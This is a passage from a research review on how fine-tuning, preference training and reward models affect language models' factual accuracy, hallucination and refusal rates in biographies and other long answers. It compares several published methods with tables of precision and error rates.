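The study repeated the experiment with summaries of books and films (2,257 titles for training and 301 for testing) and with explanations of medical terms (500 for training and 100 for testing). The human-written text again came from Wikipedia. The table shows precision.

| Subject | Model | Before extra training | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, claims the probe accepts | Own, random claims | Own, supported claims |
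|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6% | 34.4% | 64.8% | 52.1% | 67.5% |
| Plots | Gemma | 28.7% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 34.5% | 50.9% |
| Plots | Llama 2 | 47.4% | 25.8% | 37.3% | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6% | 56.8% | 64.1% | 41.1% | 60.9% |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 43.6% | 44.1% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 54.6% |
| Medical terms | Llama 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 54.7% | 41.2% | 57.9% |

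The effect was largest for plot summaries. Training on Wikipedia text left precision about 30 points lower than training on the models' own supported claims. It also made Gemma and Llama 2 less accurate than they were before the training, even though their summaries became much shorter. In biographies, training on Wikipedia text had still brought some improvement, though less than the alternatives.

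Despite that decline, Llama 2 made fewer false claims about plots. Its error rate rose from 53% to 74%, but its summaries shrank from 21 claims to 10 and it began to refuse some requests, so false claims per prompt fell from about 11 to 7. True claims fell much further, from 10 to 2.4.

The differences are smaller for medical terms. The models' own supported claims beat Wikipedia text by 4 to 11 points, and the results are noisier, partly because there were only 100 test terms. The standard deviation across seeds was 7.5 points for Gemma trained on Wikipedia text. For Mistral and Llama 2, Wikipedia text gave better results than random claims from the models' own text. True human-written text was worse than mostly false self-written text for some biographies and all the plot summaries, but this is not a general rule. It may depend on how much of the human-written text the model already knows,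 or on how many new facts the text contains.

### Other explanations for the difference

The researchers attribute the advantage of self-written text to familiarity. The best support comes from the Wikipedia text they filtered with the probe, because the source and the number of claims stay the same. In biographies, this filter raised precision from 54.9% to 66.9% for Mistral and from 36.2% to 42.6% for Gemma. It also raised precision for every model on plots and medical terms. Depending on the model and subject, filtering closed about 30% to 100% of the gap with the models' own supported claims.

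However, the probe may favour vague claims as well as familiar ones. In Mistral's biographies of the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it accepted the claims that he died, published books and was born in Germany, but rejected the claims that he was a geologist and became a professor at Halle, both of which the checker accepted. Across Mistral's biographies, the claims the probe accepted averaged 5.8 words, against 7.0 for those the checker accepted. A model can learn to replace precise claims with the same number of vague ones, and neither claim density nor error rate measures this loss of precision.

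The study's most surprising result is that training on the models' own text gave the highest precision when the probe chose the claims: 76.6% for Mistral, 62.1% for Gemma and 65.9% for Llama 2. These scores are 4 to 7 points higher than when the checker chose the claims, even though Wikipedia did not support 14–21% of the claims the probe chose. This could mean that familiarity matters more than truth, or that the models learned to write vague claims, which are hard to get wrong.

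Two annotators rated the detail in 100 biographies from the probe-trained Mistral model from 0 to 2, regardless of whether it was true. The average was 0.95, and 17 of the 100 were refusals. One biography that scored 0 stated only that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work". The annotators rated only this model's biographies. Similar ratings for the Wikipedia-trained model would help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of vagueness.

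The length control also selected different kinds of claims from the two sources. It kept the first claims on the page for Wikipedia, and the claims that the checker was most confident about for the models' own text. In the Barack Obama example, the Wikipedia version includes his exact date of birth and the year he graduated from Columbia, while Mistral's own version names his birthplace and university without those dates. This difference could matter because a model that learns to open every biography with an exact date of birth will usually be wrong about obscure people, even if it had already learned every date in the training biographies before fine-tuning.

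Another concern is that MiniCheck both selected the training claims and scored the finished biographies. It agreed with human judges on 83% of about 3,000 claims, close to GPT-4o's 84% on the same test, so it makes a fair number of mistakes. A model trained on claims that MiniCheck accepts may learn to write more claims like them, including false ones that MiniCheck also accepts. The Wikipedia text was not selected this way, so the error rates from training on it may look too high by comparison.

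The amount of training also differed. Each person had only one Wikipedia text but ten self-written ones, so the researchers trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. Taken literally, this means the models saw each Wikipedia text 100 times as often as each self-written one. Unfamiliar facts could still be the cause of the harm if they do most of it once a model has memorised them, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. In that case, a developer who trained on Wikipedia text only briefly might see less harm.

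Training on a model's own text may also protect the model's existing knowledge, regardless of which facts the text contains. Biographies generated by the model should work somewhat like the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues tested, since the model already assigns fairly high probabilities to the words it generated. The merging step changed some of the wording, but the claims still came from the model.

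More varied wording is a less likely explanation. The Wikipedia biographies were somewhat more varied than the self-written ones, and this difference was about three times as large for Llama 2 as for Mistral. The difference in variety was also about three times as large for Llama 2 on plots. If variety were the main cause, the gap on plots should therefore have been much larger for Llama 2, but it was 33 points for both models.

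### Rare people and single facts

If imitation causes the harm, the harm should fall mainly on obscure people. To test this, the researchers counted how often each test subject appeared in RedPajama, an open collection of text similar to that used in pretraining. They split the subjects into four equal groups by this count and measured how much precision rose in each when the probe, rather than the checker, chose the training claims.

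| How often the person appears in RedPajama | Gain for Mistral, Wikipedia text | Gain for Gemma, Wikipedia text | Gain for Mistral, own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least often | 26 points | 9 points | 19 points |
| Second quarter | 25 points | 7 points | 19 points |
| Third quarter | 18 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| Most often | 9 points | 9 points | 7 points |

The checker did not filter the Wikipedia text, so the Wikipedia figures compare the probe's selection with the unfiltered text. The Mistral results fit the imitation theory, because the gain was nearly three times as large for the least-mentioned people as for the most-mentioned. The smaller gain for well-known people could reflect less interference, vaguer claims, or both. Gemma's gains on Wikipedia text do not show this pattern, and neither do the gains on plots and medical terms.

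This comparison has some limits. Models start out with more errors about rare people, so they have more room to improve on them. Mistral's gains on Wikipedia text average 19.5 points, well above the 12-point difference in the overall scores, so the table is a better guide to the pattern than to the size of the effect. The table also concerns the filters rather than the source of the training biographies. A direct test of the source would compare the Wikipedia-trained model with the self-trained one separately for rare and famous people.

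The TriviaQA experiment removes the effect of length because every answer is one claim. Training on the correct answers lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2% and Llama 2's from 60.2% to 39.8%, and neither model refused any questions before or after training. The harm is obvious here, whereas it was hard to see in biographies. The harm may again depend partly on repetition. The study also did not separate errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly from errors on other questions.

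When trained on their own correct answers instead, Mistral got 72.9% of the questions it answered right and Llama 2 got 65.8%, but Mistral refused 19% of all questions and Llama 2 refused 54%. Counted over all questions, Mistral got about 59% right, more than after training on the full set of correct answers. Llama 2 got only about 30% right, fewer than after training on the full set. Llama 2's apparent gain from self-written answers therefore came with refusing many questions it could have answered.

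### Training on one subject and testing on another

Developers rarely fine-tune an assistant on biographies alone, so it matters whether these effects carry over to other subjects. The researchers tested this for Mistral and Llama 2, but only with text the models had generated. The experiments therefore tested whether brevity, refusals and accuracy transfer, but not whether the harm from unfamiliar Wikipedia facts does. The table gives the results for Mistral trained on supported claims.

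| Training subject | Test subject | Refusals | Claims per answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Biographies | 1.2% | 63.1 | 70.4% |
| Biographies | Biographies | 27.6% | 11.2 | 30.5% |
| Plots | Biographies | 50.1% | 13.4 | 32.1% |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 5.1% | 9.6 | 49.5% |
| No extra training | Medical terms | 0.0% | 66.4 | 65.4% |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 0.1% | 21.0 | 47.1% |

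The models wrote brief biographies whatever subject they were trained on, but refusals did not transfer consistently between subjects. The model trained on biographies refused more than a quarter of requests for biographies but almost none for medical terms. The model trained on plots refused half the requests for biographies. Its error rate was close to that of the model trained on biographies, but it described far fewer people, so some of its accuracy may come from refusing requests about people who are harder to describe correctly.

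The model trained on medical terms gives clearer evidence that error rates can fall without many refusals. It still described 95% of the people, and its error rate on biographies fell by 21 points, although it also wrote much shorter answers. But training on medical terms did not always improve accuracy on other tasks. After this training, Llama 2's precision on plot summaries fell from 47.4% to 38.2%, even though it refused 36% of the requests.

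## Experiments with preference and reward training

After SFT, developers usually train a model further on judgements about which answers are better. Unfamiliar facts can appear in the answers the model is trained to prefer, or in the examples used to train a reward model, which scores answers. In one small experiment, training a model to prefer biographies with unfamiliar facts did far more damage than training it to imitate them in SFT. The model wrote longer biographies, and the increase consisted entirely of false claims.

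### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the preferred one. For each pair, it minimises:

loss = −log *σ*(*β* × [log(*π*(*y*<sub>pref</sub>) ÷ *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>pref</sub>)) − log(*π*(*y*<sub>rej</sub>) ÷ *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>rej</sub>))])

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability the model gives to an answer *y*, and *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability it gave before DPO. The constant *β* controls how far the model drifts from its starting point, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. While SFT pulls a model towards the training answers, DPO depends only on the difference within each pair, so a model can exaggerate that difference and write text unlike either answer.

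The effect on fabrication therefore depends on how the two answers differ. In a hypothetical pair, the preferred biography gives Maja Jager's exact date of birth, taken from Wikipedia, and the rejected one says only that she was born around 1990. A model that doesn't know the date can learn it from this pair, but it can also learn to favour exact dates in general. If the model wrote both biographies from memory, their style will be similar, and the more accurate one will probably contain more facts the model knows.

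### Ranking a model's own biographies

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used pairs of the second kind. They had Llama 1 7B write ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people and formed up to 45 pairs per person. In each pair, they marked as preferred the biography with the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia. They trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the biographies with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO, and tested both on biographies of 59 other people.

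The researchers also tried a ranking that needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the 20 answers that fell in the largest group of matching answers. The table shows the average number of claims per biography, with error rates calculated from the pooled counts.

| Model | Training | True claims | False claims | All claims | Error rate |
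|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 25.9 | 47% |
| Llama 1 | DPO, ranked by Wikipedia support | 14.8 | 3.8 | 18.6 | 20% |
| Llama 1 | DPO, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 22% |
| Llama 2 | SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 17.4 | 30% |
| Llama 2 | DPO, ranked by Wikipedia support | 17.1 | 2.0 | 19.1 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 15% |

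With the Wikipedia ranking, Llama 1 wrote shorter biographies and Llama 2 wrote slightly longer ones, but both made more true claims and far fewer false ones. The error rate can therefore fall without answers getting shorter. Human raters also found that Llama 1 improved, from 58% of claims correct to 85%.

The confidence ranking is more relevant to unfamiliar claims, because it ranks biographies higher when Llama 1 gives consistent answers about the facts they cover. It removed 60–76% of the false claims without any information about which claims were true, though it also removed some true ones. It is a crude measure of familiarity, however, because the score doesn't depend on whether the consistent answer agrees with the claim. If Llama 1 always answers that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, a biography that calls him a flautist still gets the highest possible score for that claim.

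### Preferring biographies written with retrieval

Lin and colleagues extended their pilot on Llama 2 7B to compare two kinds of preference pairs. They trained one DPO model on the base model's own samples, ranked by FActScore. They trained the other to prefer biographies the base model wrote when given Wikipedia passages over ones it wrote without them. The table compares each model with its SFT counterpart.

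| Training | FActScore | True claims | False claims | All claims | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 | 35.2 | 62% |
| DPO, own samples ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 36.1 | 57% |
| SFT on biographies with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 37.2 | 64% |
| DPO, retrieval preferred to memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 | 47.6 | 73% |

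Ranking the model's own samples added two true claims per biography and removed about one false claim. Preferring the retrieval-based biographies added 11.2 false claims per biography and removed 0.8 true ones. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of claims accounts for 64% of the rise in false claims and the higher error rate for 36%. FActScore fell by 12 points, whereas the two models in the SFT pilot differed by only 2, so this result is much less likely to be due to chance.

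The model probably did not copy this extra length from the preferred biographies. The base model made slightly fewer claims about the test people with retrieval than from memory, so the preferred training biographies were probably no longer than the rejected ones. Perhaps DPO exaggerated some other feature of retrieval-based text, such as its specific dates and names, and the model supplied such details for everyone. Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to information the model did not know.

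But the two sets of pairs differ in more than familiarity. The retrieval-based biographies had a different style from the ones they were paired with, and nobody checked that the preferred biography in each pair was more accurate. A better control would use pairs in which the model wrote both biographies with retrieval, with the more accurate one marked as preferred. The preferred biographies would still contain unfamiliar facts, but their style would differ less from that of the rejected ones. Fewer refusals could also explain part of the rise in claims.

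Even with its own samples, Lin and colleagues' model improved much less than Tian and colleagues' models did. This may be because Tian and colleagues tested on well-known people, while Lin and colleagues' test set also includes obscure ones. For an obscure person, every sample may be mostly wrong, so choosing the best one helps little.

### How a reward model scores unfamiliar claims

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, a reward model or another checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kang and colleagues extend their imitation theory to this setting. In their extended theory, the model defaults on unfamiliar prompts to the kind of answer that gets the highest average reward on them.

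The experiments tested this on Llama 2 7B with the same exam and trivia questions as before, but let the model abstain. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. On a four-choice exam question, a random guess scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, so guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3, but worse if it scores 0. As the questions became less familiar, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

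Reward models also have default predictions for unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained several to predict whether an answer was correct, using familiar examples that were half correct and half wrong. Models whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, while those whose unfamiliar examples were all wrong increasingly rated them as wrong.

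When a reward model's training examples come from a stronger model, many of the claims in them will be true but unfamiliar to the reward model, which may then learn to accept unfamiliar claims in general. If the examples come from the reward model's own base model, the unfamiliar claims will mostly be wrong guesses, and the reward model should learn to reject them. Kang and colleagues call reward models trained the second way "conservative".

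### When a claim is worth stating

For biographies, Kang and colleagues use a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, stating it earns an average of:

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

Omitting a claim gives zero reward, so the model should include it only if *p*, the probability that it is correct, is above 60%. For example, the model should include someone's profession if *p* is 80%, since the expected reward is +1, but omit a university if *p* is 10%, since the expected reward is −2.5.

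Now suppose the reward model recognises every true claim but also accepts a share *e* of the false ones. A false claim then earns an average of 2*e* − 3(1 − *e*) = 5*e* − 3, and the expected reward for stating a claim becomes:

2*p* + (1 − *p*)(5*e* − 3)

Setting this to zero gives a break-even probability of:

*p* = (3 − 5*e*) ÷ (5 − 5*e*)

| False claims that the reward model accepts | Confidence needed to state a claim |
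|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% or more | 0% |

Once the reward model accepts 60% of false claims, even a wild guess is worth stating. This is most likely for obscure people, because a reward model that accepts unfamiliar claims makes most of its mistakes on them. The break-even confidence therefore falls for the people whose biographies require the most caution.

If the reward model instead catches every false claim but rejects a share *m* of the true ones, the break-even confidence rises to 0.6 ÷ (1 − *m*). It is 75% when the reward model rejects 20% of true claims, and no claim is worth stating when it rejects more than 40%. A conservative reward model can therefore reduce fabrication but also make the language model leave out true details.

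Actual training follows these thresholds only loosely, because Kang and colleagues also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point and because claims within a biography depend on each other. The calculation still explains why an overestimating reward model should encourage fabrication, even though the rule itself penalises false claims more than it rewards true ones.

### GPT-3.5's answers and the base model's own

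Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on biographies and on plots of books and films. They trained one on answers from GPT-3.5 and the other on answers from Llama 2 7B, using the same prompts and 10,000 examples labelled with FActScore for each. They then used each reward model to train the same SFT model further.

On unfamiliar prompts, the GPT-3.5-trained reward model greatly overestimated the reward, but the one trained on Llama 2's own answers did not. The table shows the average share of true claims after training.

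| | SFT only | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Reward model trained on the base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Both reward models lowered the error rate, but the overestimating one lowered it less. Changing the reward model's training data reduced the error rate from 47% to 36% for biographies and from 46% to 20% for plots.

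As people and titles became more obscure, the SFT model made fewer true claims and more false ones. The model trained with the conservative reward made at least as many true claims as the SFT model at every level of familiarity, and far fewer false ones. The two reinforcement learning models made similar numbers of true claims, so the conservative reward mainly removed false claims. Claim density therefore fell, whereas it rose after Lin and colleagues' retrieval-based DPO.

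The answers about *The Whales of August*, a film of intermediate familiarity, show the change. The SFT model named the two elderly sisters, the actresses and a fictional town. The model with the conservative reward wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For *Sam and Friends*, a less familiar title, the SFT model invented a furry yellow dog and its owner. The conservative-reward model gave less detail but still made an error. It correctly mentioned puppets but wrongly called the programme a series of short films.

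These answers were short even before reinforcement learning, because the SFT targets were only the first sentences of Wikipedia articles. The results may not apply to biographies with dozens of claims. FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce claims that FActScore marks as correct. Kang and colleagues do not report refusals.

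The experiment supports the imitation theory only indirectly. It changed the reward model's training data but not the SFT biographies, so it can't show that unfamiliar SFT biographies cause fabrication. The two reward models also differed in more than familiarity. The one trained on Llama 2's answers had training data that was more like the text it later had to score and probably contained a larger share of false claims. Either difference could make it stricter or more accurate. Training a reward model on GPT-3.5's answers with the same proportion of false claims as Llama 2's would help separate these explanations.

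### Later studies with reinforcement learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained a reward model on the base model's own claims, which they had checked against Wikipedia. When they rewarded only the average truth score of an answer's claims, FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. But recall on another long-answer test, LongWiki, fell from 0.661 to 0.369, meaning the answers contained far fewer of the expected supported facts. When they also rewarded answers for covering facts that the base model knew, FActScore was 61.2% and recall was 0.681.

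A break-even calculation explains why rewarding the average makes answers shorter. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims are true, adding a claim raises the expected share of true claims only if:

(*S* + *p*) ÷ (*T* + 1) > *S* ÷ *T*, or *p* > *S* ÷ *T*

In a biography that is 90% accurate, even a claim with an 80% chance of being true lowers the reward, so the best strategy is to state only the most certain fact. Kang and colleagues' rule has a fixed threshold, so it does not create this incentive.

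Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined the share of supported claims with a reward for relevance. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8. DPO on the model's own samples reached nearly the same precision (46.6%) but fewer supported claims (12.1).

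They also varied the reward for detail and measured the effect across six sets of long answers, including biographies. A strong reward for detail increased supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2 per answer and unsupported ones from 10.8 to 17.0. About 29% of the extra claims were unsupported, close to the 27% in the shorter answers. Claim density can therefore rise without a much higher error rate, but the extra claims may be irrelevant. In an early run, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

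An even stricter reward gives an answer 1 point if the checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding a claim can never raise this reward, so only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages it from dropping detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that the model wrote overly short and uninformative answers when this penalty was weak. With a suitable penalty, Qwen 3 8B's claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. False claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while true claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

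The average error rate per biography in that experiment fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Pooling the counts across biographies gives lower rates, 71% before training and 37% after, which suggests that longer biographies were more accurate. This would happen if the model wrote less about people it hardly knew. Refusals could also explain part of the drop. The model sometimes acknowledged uncertainty in long answers, but the study counts refusals only for short questions, where they rose to 55.2% on PopQA.

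Not all of these gains have been replicated. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five published methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 490 biographies. Lin and colleagues' full method, which covers general instructions as well as factual ones, reduced false claims from 15.6 to 12.9 per biography and true claims from 12.0 to 10.6. Average precision hardly changed, from 35.1% before training to 33.8% after. The method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reached only 34.2%, although Amatya and colleagues gave it about a tenth of the original training.

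The highest precision, 37.4%, came from a method called FAITH, whose biographies averaged only 0.6 claims each. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers, a larger change than any method had made.

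## Trials that delete, replace or flag unfamiliar claims

If unfamiliar claims in the training answers cause fabrication, removing them should reduce it, and so should teaching the model the missing facts beforehand. Both methods made biographies more accurate in most trials. A third method, which keeps the claims but trains the model to list the ones it doubts, had no clear effect on the error rate. The best scores can be misleading, however, because the top method in the main comparison worked mostly by making the model refuse to describe obscure people.

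### Five versions of the same training answers

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen 3 4B on about 3,500 Open Assistant prompts, with the same training settings each time. One model learned the original human answers. The others learned answers that four different methods had produced:

- FLAME, designed by Lin and colleagues, first asks a classifier whether a prompt needs factual knowledge. If it does, the base model reads a few similar examples from the training set and writes its own answer, which replaces the human one.
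- UNIT-cut is the filter that Wu and colleagues designed, which drops claims with high uncertainty under claim-conditioned probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts like FLAME but has the base model expand its first draft into a longer one. GPT-4o-mini checks each claim in the longer draft against Wikipedia and writes an answer from the supported ones.
- Recall Rewrite removes the claims in the human answer that fail Becker and colleagues' five-question test.

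The last two methods return a refusal if too little of an answer remains. Recall Rewrite made very little change to most of the 3,165 answers that it did not turn into refusals. The median answer kept 97% of its characters, and 1,127 answers lost no claims. Sometimes the rewriter replaced a missing fact with a vaguer statement. One human answer included the joke that a woodchuck would chuck a pound of wood a day, since it eats up to a pound of vegetation. This figure was unfamiliar to the base model, so the rewriter changed the amount of wood to "a modest amount".

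The table gives the results on Bios, with false claims calculated from the published counts as before.

| Training answers | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 99.2% | 28.3 | 64.0% | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| FLAME | 98.8% | 30.2 | 66.0% | 19.7 | 10.1 |
| UNIT-cut | 99.4% | 22.5 | 54.9% | 12.3 | 10.1 |
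| Evidence Rewrite | 98.8% | 17.5 | 57.7% | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 49.6% | 18.4 | 43.8% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Recall Rewrite, fewer training refusals | 86.8% | 15.7 | 56.1% | 7.6 | 6.0 |

### Fewer false claims without more refusals

The UNIT-cut model made 5,043 supported claims across the 500 prompts, only 18 fewer than the model trained on human answers. It also made about 2,860 fewer false claims. Both models refused almost no prompts, so refusals can't explain the difference.

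The UNIT-cut biographies had about a fifth fewer claims, and nearly all of the reduction was in false claims. Leaving out a fifth of the claims at random would have removed about 1,000 true ones. The actual pattern is what we would expect if the model had learned to omit details it did not know. It might also have learned to replace exact dates and names with vaguer statements, which a checker accepts more often. The filter could encourage this because it disadvantages long claims. Becker and colleagues did not measure how specific the biographies were.

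On WildHalu, UNIT-cut lowered false claims per prompt from 4.9 to 3.8, again with no loss of true claims. Recall Rewrite lowered them to 2.3, but true claims also fell, from 16.1 to 12.3.

Recall Rewrite had the lowest error rate on Bios, 43.8%, but its model refused 252 of the 500 prompts and made about half as many true claims as the model trained on human answers. If the model trained on human answers had refused the same 252 prompts, it would have made 7.7 false and 7.3 true claims per prompt. The refusals therefore account for about three-quarters of the fall in false claims per prompt, from 18.0 to 4.0. The rest comes from changes to the other 248 biographies, which removed 3.8 false claims per prompt but also 2.2 true ones.

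With 100 training refusals instead of 302 (the last row of the table), Recall Rewrite had a slightly higher error rate than UNIT-cut and far fewer true claims. Stricter versions of its test lowered the error rate to about 50%, but the models still made only about 6 true claims per prompt. So on Bios, Recall Rewrite's more elaborate test of what the base model knows has no clear advantage over UNIT-cut's test, which takes less compute, unless a developer wants a model that refuses often.

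Recall Rewrite had a similar effect on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. False claims on Bios fell from 18.0 to 8.3 per prompt, while refusals rose from 3 to 120.

### Whom the Recall Rewrite model refused

A refusal is useful if the model would otherwise have written mostly falsehoods. To check whether it would have, Becker and colleagues looked at what the model trained on human answers wrote about the same people and things.

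| Share of true claims in the other model's answer | Refused prompts, Bios | Refused prompts, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 224 | 31 |
| 40–70% | 23 | 15 |
| 70% or more | 1 | 8 |
| The other model also refused | 4 | 1 |

Nearly all the refusals on Bios prevented a largely false biography. The one clear exception was Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the Brazilian president, about whom the other model made 39 true claims and 13 false ones. On WildHalu, the model more often refused to describe things it probably knew. For example, it refused to describe Lovenox, an anti-clotting drug, although all 21 of the other model's claims about it were correct.

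Where both models wrote a biography, the Recall Rewrite model made fewer false claims about 215 of the 248 people and more about 22. Sometimes it replaced false claims with true ones rather than just omitting them. Asked about Monocle3, the model trained on human answers described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells, with 15 true claims and no false ones. Both models started from the same base model, so training on the human answers had apparently failed to bring out something the base model knew. But the Recall Rewrite model sometimes invented details as freely as before. Of its 22 claims about the Pokémon Glaceon, 15 were false, including that it has wings and a pointed snout.

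Refusing about half the people in Bios is reasonable only because the model knows so little about them. The UnknownBench results show whether it also refuses questions it could answer. Half of the questions have an answer, so the rate of false refusals follows from the two parts of the F1 score, recall (the share of unanswerable questions refused) and precision (the share of refusals that were correct):

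share of answerable questions refused = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

| Type of unanswerable question | Human answers: unanswerable refused | Human answers: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on a false premise | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Asks about an invented concept | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Has an ordinary noun replaced by an invented one | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

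Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the share of answerable questions that the model refused. For false premises, these extra refusals outweighed the benefit, and the share of all questions handled correctly fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. For the other two types, that share rose by 3 to 4 points. The model became better at recognising invented things, but also more likely to refuse in general.

Some false refusals were unrelated to knowledge. On an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and opinions. Its training data included a refusal to "Tell me a funny joke!", which the rewriting model had produced by mistake. When its answers contained no refusal, the model did as well as the one trained on human answers. Becker and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the rewriter, for example by forbidding a refusal when no claims have been removed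 from an answer.

### Why the base model's own answers did not help

FLAME assumes that a base model's own answers contain only what it knows. Lin and colleagues had reported that the method helped, but in Becker and colleagues' comparison it raised the error rate by 2 points. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, found no benefit either. Llama 3 8B's error rate averaged 69.7% after training on biographies it had written itself and 67.3% after training on Wikipedia text.

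The main problem with training a model on its own answers is that base models guess. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) showed Llama 3 8B four sample biographies, then had it write about random people from Wikipedia. Only 13% of its statements were correct. The model matches the samples' level of detail whether or not it has learned the facts. Under the imitation theory, training on these confident guesses should teach much the same habit as training on human answers. A self-written answer may also leave out facts that the model had learned and the human answer included.

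Checking the base model's claims against Wikipedia recovered some of the expected benefit. Evidence Rewrite had an error rate of 57.7%, compared with 66.0% for FLAME. More than half of this reduction depended on the longer second draft. Without it, the error rate was 62.2%, and the model made 13.4 claims per answer instead of 17.5. The second draft made the biographies both longer and more accurate, which is hard to explain if these methods help only by shortening the training answers.

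These results may seem to conflict with *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, where Gemma and Llama 2 did better after training on mostly false biographies they had generated than after training on Wikipedia text. One possible reason is that the human-written texts differed. The Wikipedia openings probably contained many facts unfamiliar to those models, whereas about four-fifths of the knowledge-dependent claims in Open Assistant were already familiar to Qwen's base model, so there was less to gain from replacing Open Assistant's answers with guesses.

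### Removing wrong statements

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* also removes false claims from the base model's answers, but it lets developers control how cautious the resulting model is. The base model writes five biographies of each person. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks every statement against the person's Wikipedia article, and the five biographies are then ranked by accuracy. HALT takes one, deletes its wrong statements and trains on what is left. If nothing is left, the training answer is "Unsure from here".

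The threshold determines which of the five biographies HALT uses. A less accurate biography leaves fewer correct statements, so the trained model becomes more cautious. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the most cautious setting kept only the date of his death. The middle setting also kept his approximate birth year and the fact that he was a Christian saint, and the most permissive setting added his feast day.

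When the steps of a mathematics, medical or coding answer build on each other, HALT instead cuts the answer at the first mistake and replaces the rest with "Unsure from here". A single Llama 3 70B model trained on all four kinds of task at the most cautious setting reached an average correctness of 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained an average of 25% of the desired content, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. These averages are a poor guide to results on biographies, which were the hardest of the four tasks for the base models.

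For biographies alone, the study plots correctness but gives numbers only for F1, which here combines correctness and completeness. Completeness is the number of correct statements divided by the number of statements in Wikipedia's opening summary.

| Model | Wikipedia summaries | Answers trimmed to HALT's length | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
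| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

HALT improved the balance for the two Llama models but not for Mistral or Gemma, whose base models were the least accurate about the people in the test. Only about 6% of the statements in the biographies those two base models wrote were correct, or 0.6 per biography, which means many of their training answers must have been almost empty. If completeness is measured only against the base model's correct statements, HALT scores 0.57 to 0.68 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.20 to 0.35. This measure favors HALT, because a biography with one correct sentence can count as complete.

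The trimmed answers are a control for length. The researchers cut a random number of statements from the end of each answer, regardless of whether they were correct, so that the average length matched HALT's. The resulting models had far lower F1 scores than HALT, which shows that short training answers alone do not produce a good balance of accuracy and completeness. But F1 also falls when a model leaves out correct facts, and the researchers omitted the trimmed biographies from their plots because they were less than 5% complete. The control therefore doesn't show whether trimming also lowers the error rate.

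Some of the HALT model's caution may also depend on the wording of its prompts. The paper's examples of training data include the instruction "Only list facts about the person that you are certain about".

### Keeping the claim and listing the doubt

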